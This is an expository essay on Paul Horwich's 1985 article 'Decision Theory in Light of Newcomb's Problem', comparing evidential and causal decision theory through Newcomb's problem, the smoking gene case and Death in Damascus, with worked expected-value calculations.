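# Paul Horwich's "Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem" (1985)

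## Newcomb's problem and the two theories Horwich compares

*Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985) is an article by the philosopher Paul Horwich on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally among acts whose outcomes are uncertain. The usual method is to weight the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome when doing the act is treated as evidence of what will happen. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act one expects to cause the best outcome, ignoring any correlation that the act does not cause. Horwich argues that we should reject CDT, using as his test case Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment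 in which the two theories lead to opposite choices.

### Nozick's puzzle

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had heard it from a mutual friend, published it in 1969. Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being with great powers of prediction. It has often predicted your choices correctly, has never been wrong about them to your knowledge, and has often been right about other people facing the choice you now face. You have two boxes in front of you. One contains $1,000, and the other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. The being has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both or let a coin decide. You know all of this.

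Nozick gave no number for the being's accuracy, only stipulating that you are almost certain its prediction is correct. Like many later writers, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent, so the only uncertainty is about the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on the prediction coming before the choice. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prediction could come at the same time as the choice, or even afterwards, as long as nothing the chooser does affects it. The problem requires that the choice be good evidence about the contents of the box and have no influence over them.

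Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on which answer was right. When Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in 1973, readers who wrote in favoured one-boxing by five to two, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Philosophers still have not settled the question.

### The two formulas

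To see where EDT and CDT differ, suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Suppose also that only money matters, and that every dollar matters equally.

It is possible to write both theories in terms of what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the outcomes a person cares about depend causally on what that person now does. In Newcomb's problem two are enough. On one of them, the opaque box holds the million and will go on holding it whatever you do, so that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. On the other, the box is empty whatever you do, and the yields are $0 and $1,000. The formulas are:

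EDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) · V(A and K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · V(A and K)

Here A is an act and K a dependency hypothesis. Σ means that the products for every K are added together. V(A and K) is the value of doing A if K is true, in this case a sum of money. Cr stands for credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. Cr(K) is the person's credence in K, and Cr(K | A) is their credence in K on the supposition that they do A. V(A) is the act's evidential score, and U(A) is its causal score. Gallow gives Lewis's causal formula in this form in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) compare the two theories in a similar notation in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, and only the weight on K differs.

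For EDT the weights come from the predictor's record. On the supposition that you one-box, the credence that the box is full is 0.99; on the supposition that you two-box, it is 0.01. So:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For CDT the weight is a single number, the same for both acts. Call it q, your present credence that the box is full:

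U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher for every value of q, so the recommendation is the same whether a person thinks the box is almost certainly full or almost certainly empty.

Despite the gap between $990,000 and $11,000, the two theories need not disagree about how much money people will win. For someone who is already certain of two-boxing, and whose q is therefore 0.01, CDT's score for two-boxing is $11,000, the same as EDT's. The theories disagree about what one-boxing is worth in comparison. EDT values it at $990,000, the amount one should expect supposing one has one-boxed, while CDT values it at $10,000, because the box in front of this person is probably empty and leaving the other $1,000 behind would not fill it.

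The causal formula is causal only in its choice of the Ks. Suppose you divided the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", and gave these their unconditional credences of 0.99 and 0.01. The same sum would then score one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, which is the evidential answer. CDT rules out this division because whether the predictor is right depends causally on what you do. A user of CDT therefore has to know what depends causally on what before starting the calculation. EDT can use either division because, as Gallow explains, its weights are already conditional on the act, so V comes out the same over any set of alternatives that covers all the possibilities without overlap.

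### How good must the predictor be?

EDT would recommend one-boxing even with a far less accurate predictor. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, again the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing then has an evidential value of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has a value of (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher value when p is greater than 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 50.05%. At exactly 50.05%, both acts have a value of $500,500.

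According to Lewis's general rule, the theories conflict once the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He measures reliability as the average of two credences: that the prediction is correct given that one takes the thousand, and that it is correct given that one declines it.

The averaging matters because a Newcomb problem requires a correlation between choice and prediction, and a predictor can have a high rate of success without one. Slate argues that the paradox does not need a remarkable predictor, since one who guessed "one box" every time would have been right about more than 70% of Gardner's readers. But that predictor is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so Lewis's average is exactly 0.5, just short of the threshold. Because the opaque box is always full, EDT agrees with CDT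 that one should take both boxes.

By the 1990s Nozick had come to think that the arguments on both sides deserved some weight, partly because most one-boxers would switch if the sure $1,000 became $900,000. With r at 0.9, however, the threshold rises only to 95%, so against a 99% predictor EDT still favours one-boxing, by $990,000 to $910,000. Someone who switches in that case either is not reasoning purely as EDT requires or cares much less about additional money after the first $900,000. The second explanation is plausible, so the switch is weaker evidence than Nozick thought that people give weight to both arguments.

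### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing does not need the causal formula. It needs only a table of the payoffs.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column. According to the principle of dominance, if one act has a better outcome than another in every possible state of the world, one should choose the first. The contents of the box are already fixed, and whichever column is actual, a person who takes only that box gets $1,000 less than they could have. Lewis accepted this reasoning however reliable the predictor might be.

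The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports taking both boxes with the example of an informed friend. Your friend helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. The friend will signal you to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. You can therefore follow the advice without waiting for the signal, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the friend exists. Someone who takes only the opaque box acts against the advice of anyone who knew what was in the boxes and wanted the best for the chooser.

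Both sides accept, however, that dominance reasoning can fail. A student who dislikes studying might reason that she will either pass or fail the exam, and that studying would waste an evening in either case, so she decides not to study. Her mistake is to ignore that her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, either causally or probabilistically, depending on how "independent" is understood. The student's reasoning fails on both readings, because studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since what someone chose is good evidence of what was in the box.

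According to the textbook, the whole dispute is about which kind of independence the dominance argument requires. Defenders of CDT require causal independence and so accept the decision table, while defenders of EDT require probabilistic independence and think two-boxers repeat the student's error. Isaacs and Levinstein, who themselves think EDT is flawed, explain that evidentialists work out how well one would do by performing an act by looking only at the possibilities in which one performs it. Cr(K | A) is how likely K is among those possibilities. The dominance argument is powerful for anyone who already holds that causal independence is enough, but it gives an evidentialist no separate reason to accept that. One-boxers point out that they tend to end up richer, though that argument has its own difficulties.

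### CDT before 1985, and Horwich's article

When Nozick's paper appeared, the decision theory most philosophers knew was Richard Jeffrey's, now called EDT, which averages an act's payoffs using credences conditional on that act. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Ellery Eells's book on rational decision describes Nozick's problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance. CDT grew out of the attempt to follow dominance while still maximising an expected value.

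Robert Stalnaker proposed the first version in a letter to Lewis in 1972. He suggested replacing the credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, given that I one-box, with the credence in the conditional "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it." Since the choice doesn't affect the prediction, this equals the unconditional credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Gibbard and Harper developed and published the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), after circulating a working paper of the same title in January 1976. In 1980, Brian Skyrms, who distrusted such conditionals because they are ambiguous, averaged instead over the factors outside the agent's influence. Lewis's version, which uses dependency hypotheses, followed in 1981. Brad Armendt counts a fourth version, by Howard Sobel,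 from 1978.

The versions differ mostly in technical ways, and Gallow shows that they give the same results under fairly mild assumptions. Skyrms's worry was still a real one. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT on one plausible interpretation.

Horwich was therefore arguing against an established position. Lewis, Gibbard, Skyrms and Sobel had all helped develop the theory he was attacking. Jeffrey and Eells were closer to his side, although Eells held that EDT, properly applied by an agent who knows her own mind, also recommends two-boxing (the tickle defence). Horwich's article appeared in September 1985 in *Philosophy of Science*, whose editorial board included Skyrms and William Harper. Horwich had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1973 and had written his doctoral thesis on the structure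 of time. He returned to Newcomb's problem two years later in *Asymmetries in Time* (1987), which discusses rational choice together with causation, entropy and time travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites the book's eleventh chapter as a defence of one-boxing.

The 1985 article starts by asking whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a strong correlation between an act and something desirable is motive enough. Horwich argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the question, because the two theories normally lead to the same choices. He then gives four reasons for rejecting the causal approach. It is more complex. Its adherents must accept that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. It includes a bias about time that he considers arbitrary. And it implicitly distinguishes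 what a person ought to do from what that person ought to hope for.

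## Why ordinary choices do not decide the matter, and the appeal to simplicity

In his abstract, Horwich does not explain why EDT and CDT should agree about familiar decisions, but for most decisions the reason is easy to reconstruct.

The student deciding whether to study has to weigh dependency hypotheses about what studying would do for her. Perhaps she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't, or perhaps she would fail either way. If her decision to study is no evidence about which of these is true, then Cr(K | A) equals Cr(K), and each act gets the same score from both formulas. Studying is still good evidence of passing, but only because it helps cause it, and CDT counts that too. The theories can disagree only when an act is evidence of something important that it does not cause.

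### The smoking gene

Critics of EDT think that such acts turn up in fairly ordinary life. In their favourite example, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Smokers get the disease more often because a certain gene independently causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. You would slightly prefer to smoke, but you care much more about not getting cancer. Almost everyone thinks you should smoke, since abstaining would not change your genes. But smoking seems to be evidence that you have the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. If it does, the example threatens Horwich's claim that familiar cases are neutral.

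Some invented figures show how EDT can avoid this advice. Suppose the risk of cancer is 80% with the gene and 10% without it. Suppose also that 90% of people with the desire to smoke have the gene, compared with 10% of everyone else. All smokers and one in eight abstainers have the desire.

| Group | Share with the gene | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 73% |
| All abstainers | 20% | 24% |
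| Abstainers with the desire | 90% | 73% |
| Abstainers without the desire | 10% | 17% |

Someone who knows nothing about her own desires faces a 73% risk of cancer if she smokes and a 24% risk if she abstains. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, EDT scores smoking at −72 and abstaining at −24, so it recommends abstaining. But if she notices that she wants a cigarette, her risk is 73% whether or not she smokes. EDT then scores smoking at −72 and abstaining at −73, so it recommends smoking. CDT also scores smoking one point higher, however likely she thinks cancer is. Someone who notices that she has no desire to smoke faces a 17% risk and has no reason to smoke anyway.

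The desire *screens off* the act from the disease, meaning that once she knows about the desire, learning that she smokes gives her no further evidence about cancer. In symbols, Cr(cancer | desire and smoking) = Cr(cancer | desire). This is true in the example because, among people with the desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who resist. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, where a "tickle" is an inner sign that the agent notices before she acts.

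### What the agent has to know about herself

The tickle defence assumes that the gene leads to smoking through the desire to smoke. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the case in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke succeeds, so the desire no longer carries all the information about the gene. Ahmed answers in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, that the agent in this version is really choosing between not smoking and trying to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, even if succeeding is, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this answer in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), a critical discussion of that part of the book.

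Schwarz objects instead to the assumption that agents know what they desire. Ahmed, citing Horwich, suggests that people without full information about their own credences and utilities could not apply the rules of decision theory at all. Schwarz thinks this is a confusion. EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she could do that every time in complete ignorance of what they are. (Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not state.)

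Schwarz is right that the theory does not require self-knowledge. Ahmed's suggestion is true of someone who uses decision theory to work out what to do. But philosophers also use it as a standard for judging choices, and then it has to cover people who lack self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock argue that EDT may recommend the wrong choices to such people.

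Ahmed suggests that deliberation could supply the missing knowledge, since someone unaware of her desire would discover it once she decided to smoke and so became confident that she would. Schwarz replies that this discovery comes too late. Until she decides, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, it is no longer news, but then EDT cannot evaluate abstaining, because her credences conditional on an act she is certain not to perform are undefined.

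Ahmed has a more promising argument, based on the agent's knowledge of her reasons. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining, and you know that if you abstain, it will be because smoking is the worse news. Abstaining then shows that you tend to follow EDT, a tendency that has nothing to do with your genes. So abstaining is not good news about cancer, and EDT loses its reason to recommend it. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point: not smoking stops being good news if you know you abstained to avoid cancer.

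Schwarz then fills in the smoking story so that this argument no longer applies. People with the gene want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay well. People without it have a weak desire at most. You do not have the gene, but you don't know that, and you cannot tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that you lack it. If half of all smokers have the gene, then with the cancer risks above a smoker's risk is 45% and an abstainer's is 10%. Under EDT you should abstain, because abstaining has an expected value of −10 and smoking has one of −44. Under CDT you should smoke. Ahmed's argument from reasons does not apply, because you don't know how much you want to smoke and so don't know whether smoking is the worse news for you.

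Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but thinks that if it is, it is a problem for EDT whether or not anyone could face it. That seems a fair objection to EDT. It is a weaker objection to Horwich's claim about familiar decisions, because a person who cannot tell a mild preference from an irresistible craving is not in normal circumstances. Unconscious desires may be common, as Schwarz points out, but the example requires much greater ignorance of one's own desires.

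### Newcomb's problem and the metatickle

If self-knowledge keeps EDT from advising against smoking in the smoking gene case, it might also lead EDT to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Eells welcomed this result, but Horwich cannot, because he wants EDT to recommend one-boxing.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) sets out Eells's reasoning. Something about the agent must enable the predictor to foresee her choice. Eells assumes that this common cause of the prediction and the choice can lead a rational person to one-box only by giving her beliefs and desires that favor one-boxing. A proposition T that describes those beliefs and desires is a "metatickle", and a sophisticated agent can know T even when she feels no ordinary tickle. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), once she is certain of T, her choice gives her no further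 evidence about what is in the box. Suppose that knowing T leaves her 30% confident that the box is full, whichever choice she considers. EDT then assigns $300,000 to one-boxing and $301,000 to two-boxing, as CDT would.

Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without appealing to the common cause. On his view, people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation. A person's choice would be evidence about the box at the start of deliberation, but by the end she has already taken that evidence into account, so the act itself gives her no further evidence.

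In *Asymmetries in Time*, Horwich rejects Eells's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that an agent may know that her beliefs and desires will cause her choice without knowing how. She may doubt, for instance, that she chooses by maximising expected utility. Even if she knew all her beliefs and desires, she would then be unsure what she was going to do, so her choice could still be evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Huttegger also includes the 1985 article among the works that discuss gaps and idealisations in the metatickle argument.

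EDT favours one-boxing against any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, so it recommends taking both boxes only if self-knowledge removes almost all of the correlation between choice and prediction.

Horwich can use this reply and keep the tickle defence of smoking, because in the usual story the gene influences smoking only through the desire. A woman who has noticed her craving may not know how her desires turn into choices, or whether she will give in, but giving in would tell her nothing more about her genes. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, is good at foreseeing the choice itself, whatever produces it. The LessWrong post makes the same distinction. Its argument about reasons cannot justify two-boxing, because one-boxing is good news as long as the predictor is accurate.

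Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, includes in the definition of Newcomb's problem the condition that nothing the participants know, including how their deliberation is going and which way they lean, should change their credence that the prediction is correct given their choice. So anyone whose self-knowledge screens off the prediction is not facing Newcomb's problem. Neal is a two-boxer, so the condition is not meant to help EDT.

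Horwich's reply does not cover every smoking case. If the gene also affected how people turn desires into decisions, noticing the desire would no longer be enough. With the values used above, EDT would then recommend abstaining if smoking raised the agent's credence in cancer by more than one percentage point. Horwich could say that such a peculiar gene is really a Newcomb predictor and that the case is no longer familiar. This is plausible, but it makes the neutrality claim depend on a judgement about which cases are familiar.

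Eells answered Horwich's kind of objection with a dynamic version of the defence, in which the agent repeatedly recalculates given her current inclination until nothing changes. Huttegger develops models of deliberation in which the two theories agree more widely than philosophers had thought. The theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent, which is close to Horwich's description of someone who doubts that she maximises expected utility.

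### CDT's extra machinery

If familiar decisions give us no reason to prefer either theory, we have to choose between them on other grounds. Horwich's first reason for rejecting CDT is its "relative complexity". He does not elaborate in the abstract, but the different versions of CDT show what he could have meant.

EDT needs credences and values. Its weights are ratios of credences, since Cr(K | A) is Cr(K and A) divided by Cr(A). CDT also needs a way to represent what depends causally on what. Gibbard and Harper, who use credences in "if I were to" conditionals, need an account of when such conditionals are true. On Stalnaker's account, one is true if its second part holds in the nearest possible world where its first part does. Chance is a problem for this account. If you are not going to toss a coin, it may be true neither that it would have landed heads if tossed nor that it would have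 landed tails, and your credences in the two conditionals need not add up to one.

Skyrms and Lewis avoid such conditionals by putting the causal information into the states, so Lewis's formula works only when the states are dependency hypotheses. If the states instead group possibilities by how good they are, each state has the same value whatever the agent does, and every act gets the same score. Sobel and James Joyce have versions of CDT that avoid this restriction, but they need a more elaborate way of valuing outcomes. Joyce's method shifts credence from worlds where the agent does not perform an act to nearby worlds where she does, so it also needs a notion of nearness.

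EDT has no such restriction, which often makes its calculations easier. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this among the theory's advantages. Jeffrey and Eells also valued EDT's economy. One can share this preference without accepting the view of some positivists that causation is too obscure to use. Even if causation is a respectable concept, a theory of choice that works without it needs fewer assumptions.

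But EDT has drawbacks that CDT can avoid. To compute Cr(K | A) as a ratio, an agent needs a credence that she will do A. Isaac Levi argues that people cannot have credences about their own acts while they are still deliberating. Joyce disagrees, but adds that CDT can do without them. It is also unclear how much causal thinking EDT avoids. The woman with the craving concludes that smoking is harmless because she believes the gene works through her desire, which is a belief about causes. An evidentialist can say that this belief is part of her evidence and that the rule for choosing never mentions causation. That does make the rule simpler, but she still has as much to find out about the world as before.

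Simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory only if its rival handles the cases no better. The rule "choose the act whose best possible outcome is best" is simpler than EDT or CDT, because it needs no credences. Nobody accepts it, because following it would mean spending one's savings on lottery tickets. Likewise, if EDT recommended the wrong acts in familiar choices, its simplicity would not be a good reason to accept it.

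### The causalist reply

Causalists think that evidential decision theory does give bad advice. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a film-goer who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, exactly when there is popcorn. She is suggestible, and nearly sure that she will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences her. Sobel thinks she should plainly stay in her seat.

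Sobel gives only rankings and rough probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −2, and staying put when there is none 0. Out of 1,000 such evenings, there is popcorn on 50, and she goes on 45 of those and on 5 of the evenings without popcorn. Under CDT, going has an expected value of −9 and staying −0.1. Under EDT, going has an expected value of 8 and staying about −0.01, because there is popcorn on 45 of the 50 evenings when she goes.

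Eells's repeated recalculation does not help here. EDT's first verdict makes her expect to go, which makes her expect popcorn, which makes going look better still. Suppose she ends up 90% confident of popcorn whether or not she goes. Her act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, yet EDT still recommends going, by 8 to −1.8. Removing the correlation was enough to produce the causalist answer in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is better in both states, but here neither act is better in both.

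Ahmed's argument from reasons gives evidentialists a reply. If the film-goer heads for the lobby because EDT recommended it, the signal did not cause her to go, so her going is not evidence of popcorn. A committed follower of EDT therefore couldn't keep believing that she would go only under the signal's influence. Sobel mentions another version with the same probabilities, in which the manager reliably predicts demand and stocks popcorn to match. Going is then evidence of popcorn whatever her reasons are, but a one-boxer will now think she should go. So either EDT can recommend staying, or the case becomes Newcomb's problem, where the two sides already disagree.

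Other replies concern how unusual Newcomb's problem is. Ahmed calls it science fiction, and accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. In those, EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, and Schwarz agrees that neither answer is obviously wrong. But Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's own problem could also arise, and imagines someone who has swallowed a pill that temporarily stops her forming memories. An experimenter offers her a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque one that may hold $1,000, with the money going to charity. He tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, and that he filled today's opaque box only if she took just the opaque box then. Schwarz expects many people in her position to be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth. With these sums, EDT recommends one-boxing if the choice predicts the contents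 with more than 50.5% reliability.

Neal goes further and argues that people could run the experiment today with a predictor who used ordinary statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age or grades. The predictor would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal thinks that once people see how such predictions work, they will clearly see that they should take both boxes. This is probably the best challenge to Horwich's neutrality claim, because it replaces a mysterious being with something people understand. But the choice isn't a familiar one just because someone could arrange it, and a one-boxer who accepts a 51% predictor in the original problem has already accepted the conclusion that Neal expects people to find unattractive.

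According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel also argues that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does not do so for the right reasons. In the smoking gene case, most people would say it is all right to smoke because abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer, not because their craving was already evidence that they had the gene. If intuitions about reasons count as evidence, a familiar case may favour CDT even though both theories recommend the same act. In his abstract, Horwich claims only that the theories give the same results, which does not answer this objection. An evidentialist can reply that in everyday life "it wouldn't help" and "it would tell me nothing new" are nearly always true together, so people have rarely had to find out which of them they care about.

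## Choices with no rational option, time bias, and the gap between acting and hoping

Horwich's second reason for rejecting CDT is that its adherents must accept that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. He gives no example in his abstract, but he cites the 1978 paper in which Gibbard and Harper presented the best-known one. The reconstruction below is based on their case.

### Death in Damascus

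In *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo overnight. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. The man therefore takes being in either city as strong evidence that Death will be there too.

Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, that the ride costs $1,000, and that the predictions are 99% reliable for either city.

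| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

If the man is sure he will stay, he is 99% confident that Death will be in Damascus, so under CDT staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing $989,000. If he is sure he will flee, staying is worth $990,000 and fleeing $9,000. Whichever city he expects to choose, CDT favours the other one. Under EDT, staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing $9,000, so EDT recommends staying, because he will almost certainly die in either city and staying saves the fare.

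An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who is confident of choosing it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but the man in Damascus has no ratifiable act. Gibbard and Harper thought this correctly described his situation.

Given the man's current credences, CDT always favours one act unless the two tie. To conclude that both acts are irrational, Horwich needs the further premise that we should judge an act by the credences the agent has once he has settled on it. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, holds something close to this, although he is a two-boxer. He thinks that permission to do something should not lapse just because one acts on it.

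The objection also applies to some evidentialists. Jeffrey wanted to add a ratifiability requirement to EDT, and a strict version would also leave the man without a permissible act, so Horwich can make the objection only on behalf of plain EDT.

### Deliberating to a balance point

Many causalists reply that the man should not act on CDT's first recommendation. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, he keeps recalculating, as in Eells's dynamic version of the tickle defence, and leans towards whichever act currently scores higher until the scores are equal. If d is the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus, that happens when

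(1 − d) × $1,000,000 = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so d is 50.05%. With predictions this reliable, his credence that he will stay must also be about 50.05%. It has to be slightly more than half because fleeing is worth the fare only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus. Each act then scores $499,500.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce uses this kind of reasoning against Andy Egan, who had offered similar cases as counterexamples to CDT. Joyce thinks Egan misapplied the theory by making agents commit to an act before they had processed all their information about what their acts would cause. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from a maxim he attributes to Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. On both his account and Joyce's, deliberation ends in an equilibrium, but Joyce thinks it can be rational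 for an agent to do something she knows she will regret. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach often miscalculates expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

This answers Horwich's objection as he states it. At the balance point neither act scores worse than the other, so neither is irrational. But the man still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. If he has a randomising device, Joyce's theory lets him use it to choose. If he doesn't, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, as Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death*. Once he notices that he is on the road to Aleppo, he has a reason to turn back. Joyce can say that this reason comes too late to make his choice irrational, but that won't satisfy anyone who shares Gallow's view of permission.

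Ahmed makes the balance point look worse by letting the man toss a fair coin to choose his city. The book's author could not predict how the coin would land, so tossing it gives the man an even chance of survival and is worth $499,500 on either theory. An evidentialist would pay up to $489,500 for the coin. A causalist at the balance point would pay nothing, because he already values going to either city at $499,500. Yet if the predictions also cover whatever breaks the tie, the coin would raise the man's chance of survival from 1% to 50%. Schwarz replies that a causalist's deliberation ends with him undecided between the cities and certain not to toss. That is consistent, but it is hard to believe that the man should turn down the coin.

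One can avoid these difficulties without giving up two-boxing. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* proposes comparing acts by how much better than the alternative one should expect each to be, given that one chooses it. If the man stays, he should expect that fleeing would have been better by $979,000. If he flees, he should expect that staying would have been better by $981,000. Staying is therefore the less bad choice, and Gallow's theory recommends it, as EDT does. In Newcomb's problem the theory recommends two-boxing, which is $1,000 better whatever one chooses. However, in some unusual cases with three or more options, it favours an act that is worse than another in every state. Still, if the theory works, Horwich's second reason counts against the standard causal theory but not against causalism in general.

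Gallow also thinks CDT's instability reflects something true about the case. A friend who knew where Death was would see a huge difference between the two cities. The man cannot change his confidence that he will die, but he can still go to the city where Death isn't. The evidentialist's advice to save the fare makes this easy to forget.

### Is CDT biased about time?

Horwich's third reason is that CDT has an arbitrary time bias. He presumably has in mind how the theory treats evidence about the past. Suppose an act is equally good evidence of a benefit it will cause tomorrow and a benefit someone arranged yesterday. CDT counts only tomorrow's benefit in favour of the act, because it gives yesterday's the same probability whatever the agent does. EDT counts both. If the benefits differ relevantly only in their date, CDT's different treatment of them does look arbitrary.

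Causalists reply that the difference is not one of date, since their formula includes causal dependence but not time. In the smoking gene case, the cancer is in the future, and CDT still ignores its correlation with smoking. CDT could also give weight to the past. Price and Liu (2018) point out in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* that if declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have filled the opaque box, CDT would recommend one-boxing.

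Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle who can see the future tells you that the coin will land tails. You obviously shouldn't buy the ticket. But a version of CDT that uses the coin's objective chances values the ticket at $25, since it gives equal weight to a gain of $100 and a loss of $50. Gallow avoids this result by holding fixed everything that does not depend causally on the choice, including how the coin will land, which makes the ticket a certain loss of $50. This version of CDT holds part of the future fixed for the same reason that it holds the contents of Newcomb's box fixed, so it is not biased against the past as such.

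Horwich's objection now concerns the direction of causation. According to Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, the laws of fundamental physics work in both temporal directions in the relevant respects, so something else must explain why causes come before their effects. Hume defined the cause as the earlier of two events that regularly occur together. If that is the whole explanation, the causalist reply fails, because a preference for what one's acts cause would just be a preference for what comes after them.

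Price and Liu turn this into a dilemma, using an example the philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. Dummett imagines finding that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He thinks that after months of this, with no ordinary explanation, it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb problem because Dummett saves tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever is in the envelope.

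A causalist who calls the "Click!" useless has to say why it is not a cause. She might say that causes never come after their effects, but then she has to explain why a rational person should care about that rule when the practice seems to work so well. Or she might explain causation through agency, as some philosophers do, so that A causes B if doing A would be a rational way for someone who wanted B to get it. But then she cannot use causation to settle what is rational, because she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can know whether it is a cause. Horwich probably knew both kinds of account, since his bibliography includes work on the direction of time and work by Gasking and von Wright connecting causes with what agents can bring about.

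Price and Liu think the same problem arises for any other criterion of causation, because we can always imagine a reliable correlation that fails the criterion but still seems worth exploiting. This goes a little too far, since a two-boxer need not agree that paying for the "Click!" is worthwhile. She may hold as a basic principle that the point of acting is to make a difference. But then, as with the dominance argument, she cannot claim to have justified the principle to someone who doubts it.

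Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, accepts the connection with agency and uses it to reconcile the two theories. He starts from a tension in Lewis's work. Lewis allowed that someone with a trustworthy crystal ball could rationally ignore the known chances when forming her credences, and Price argues that this amounts to following EDT in some decisions. He proposes that causation itself is unusual in such cases, so that one should take one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and two boxes in realistic versions.

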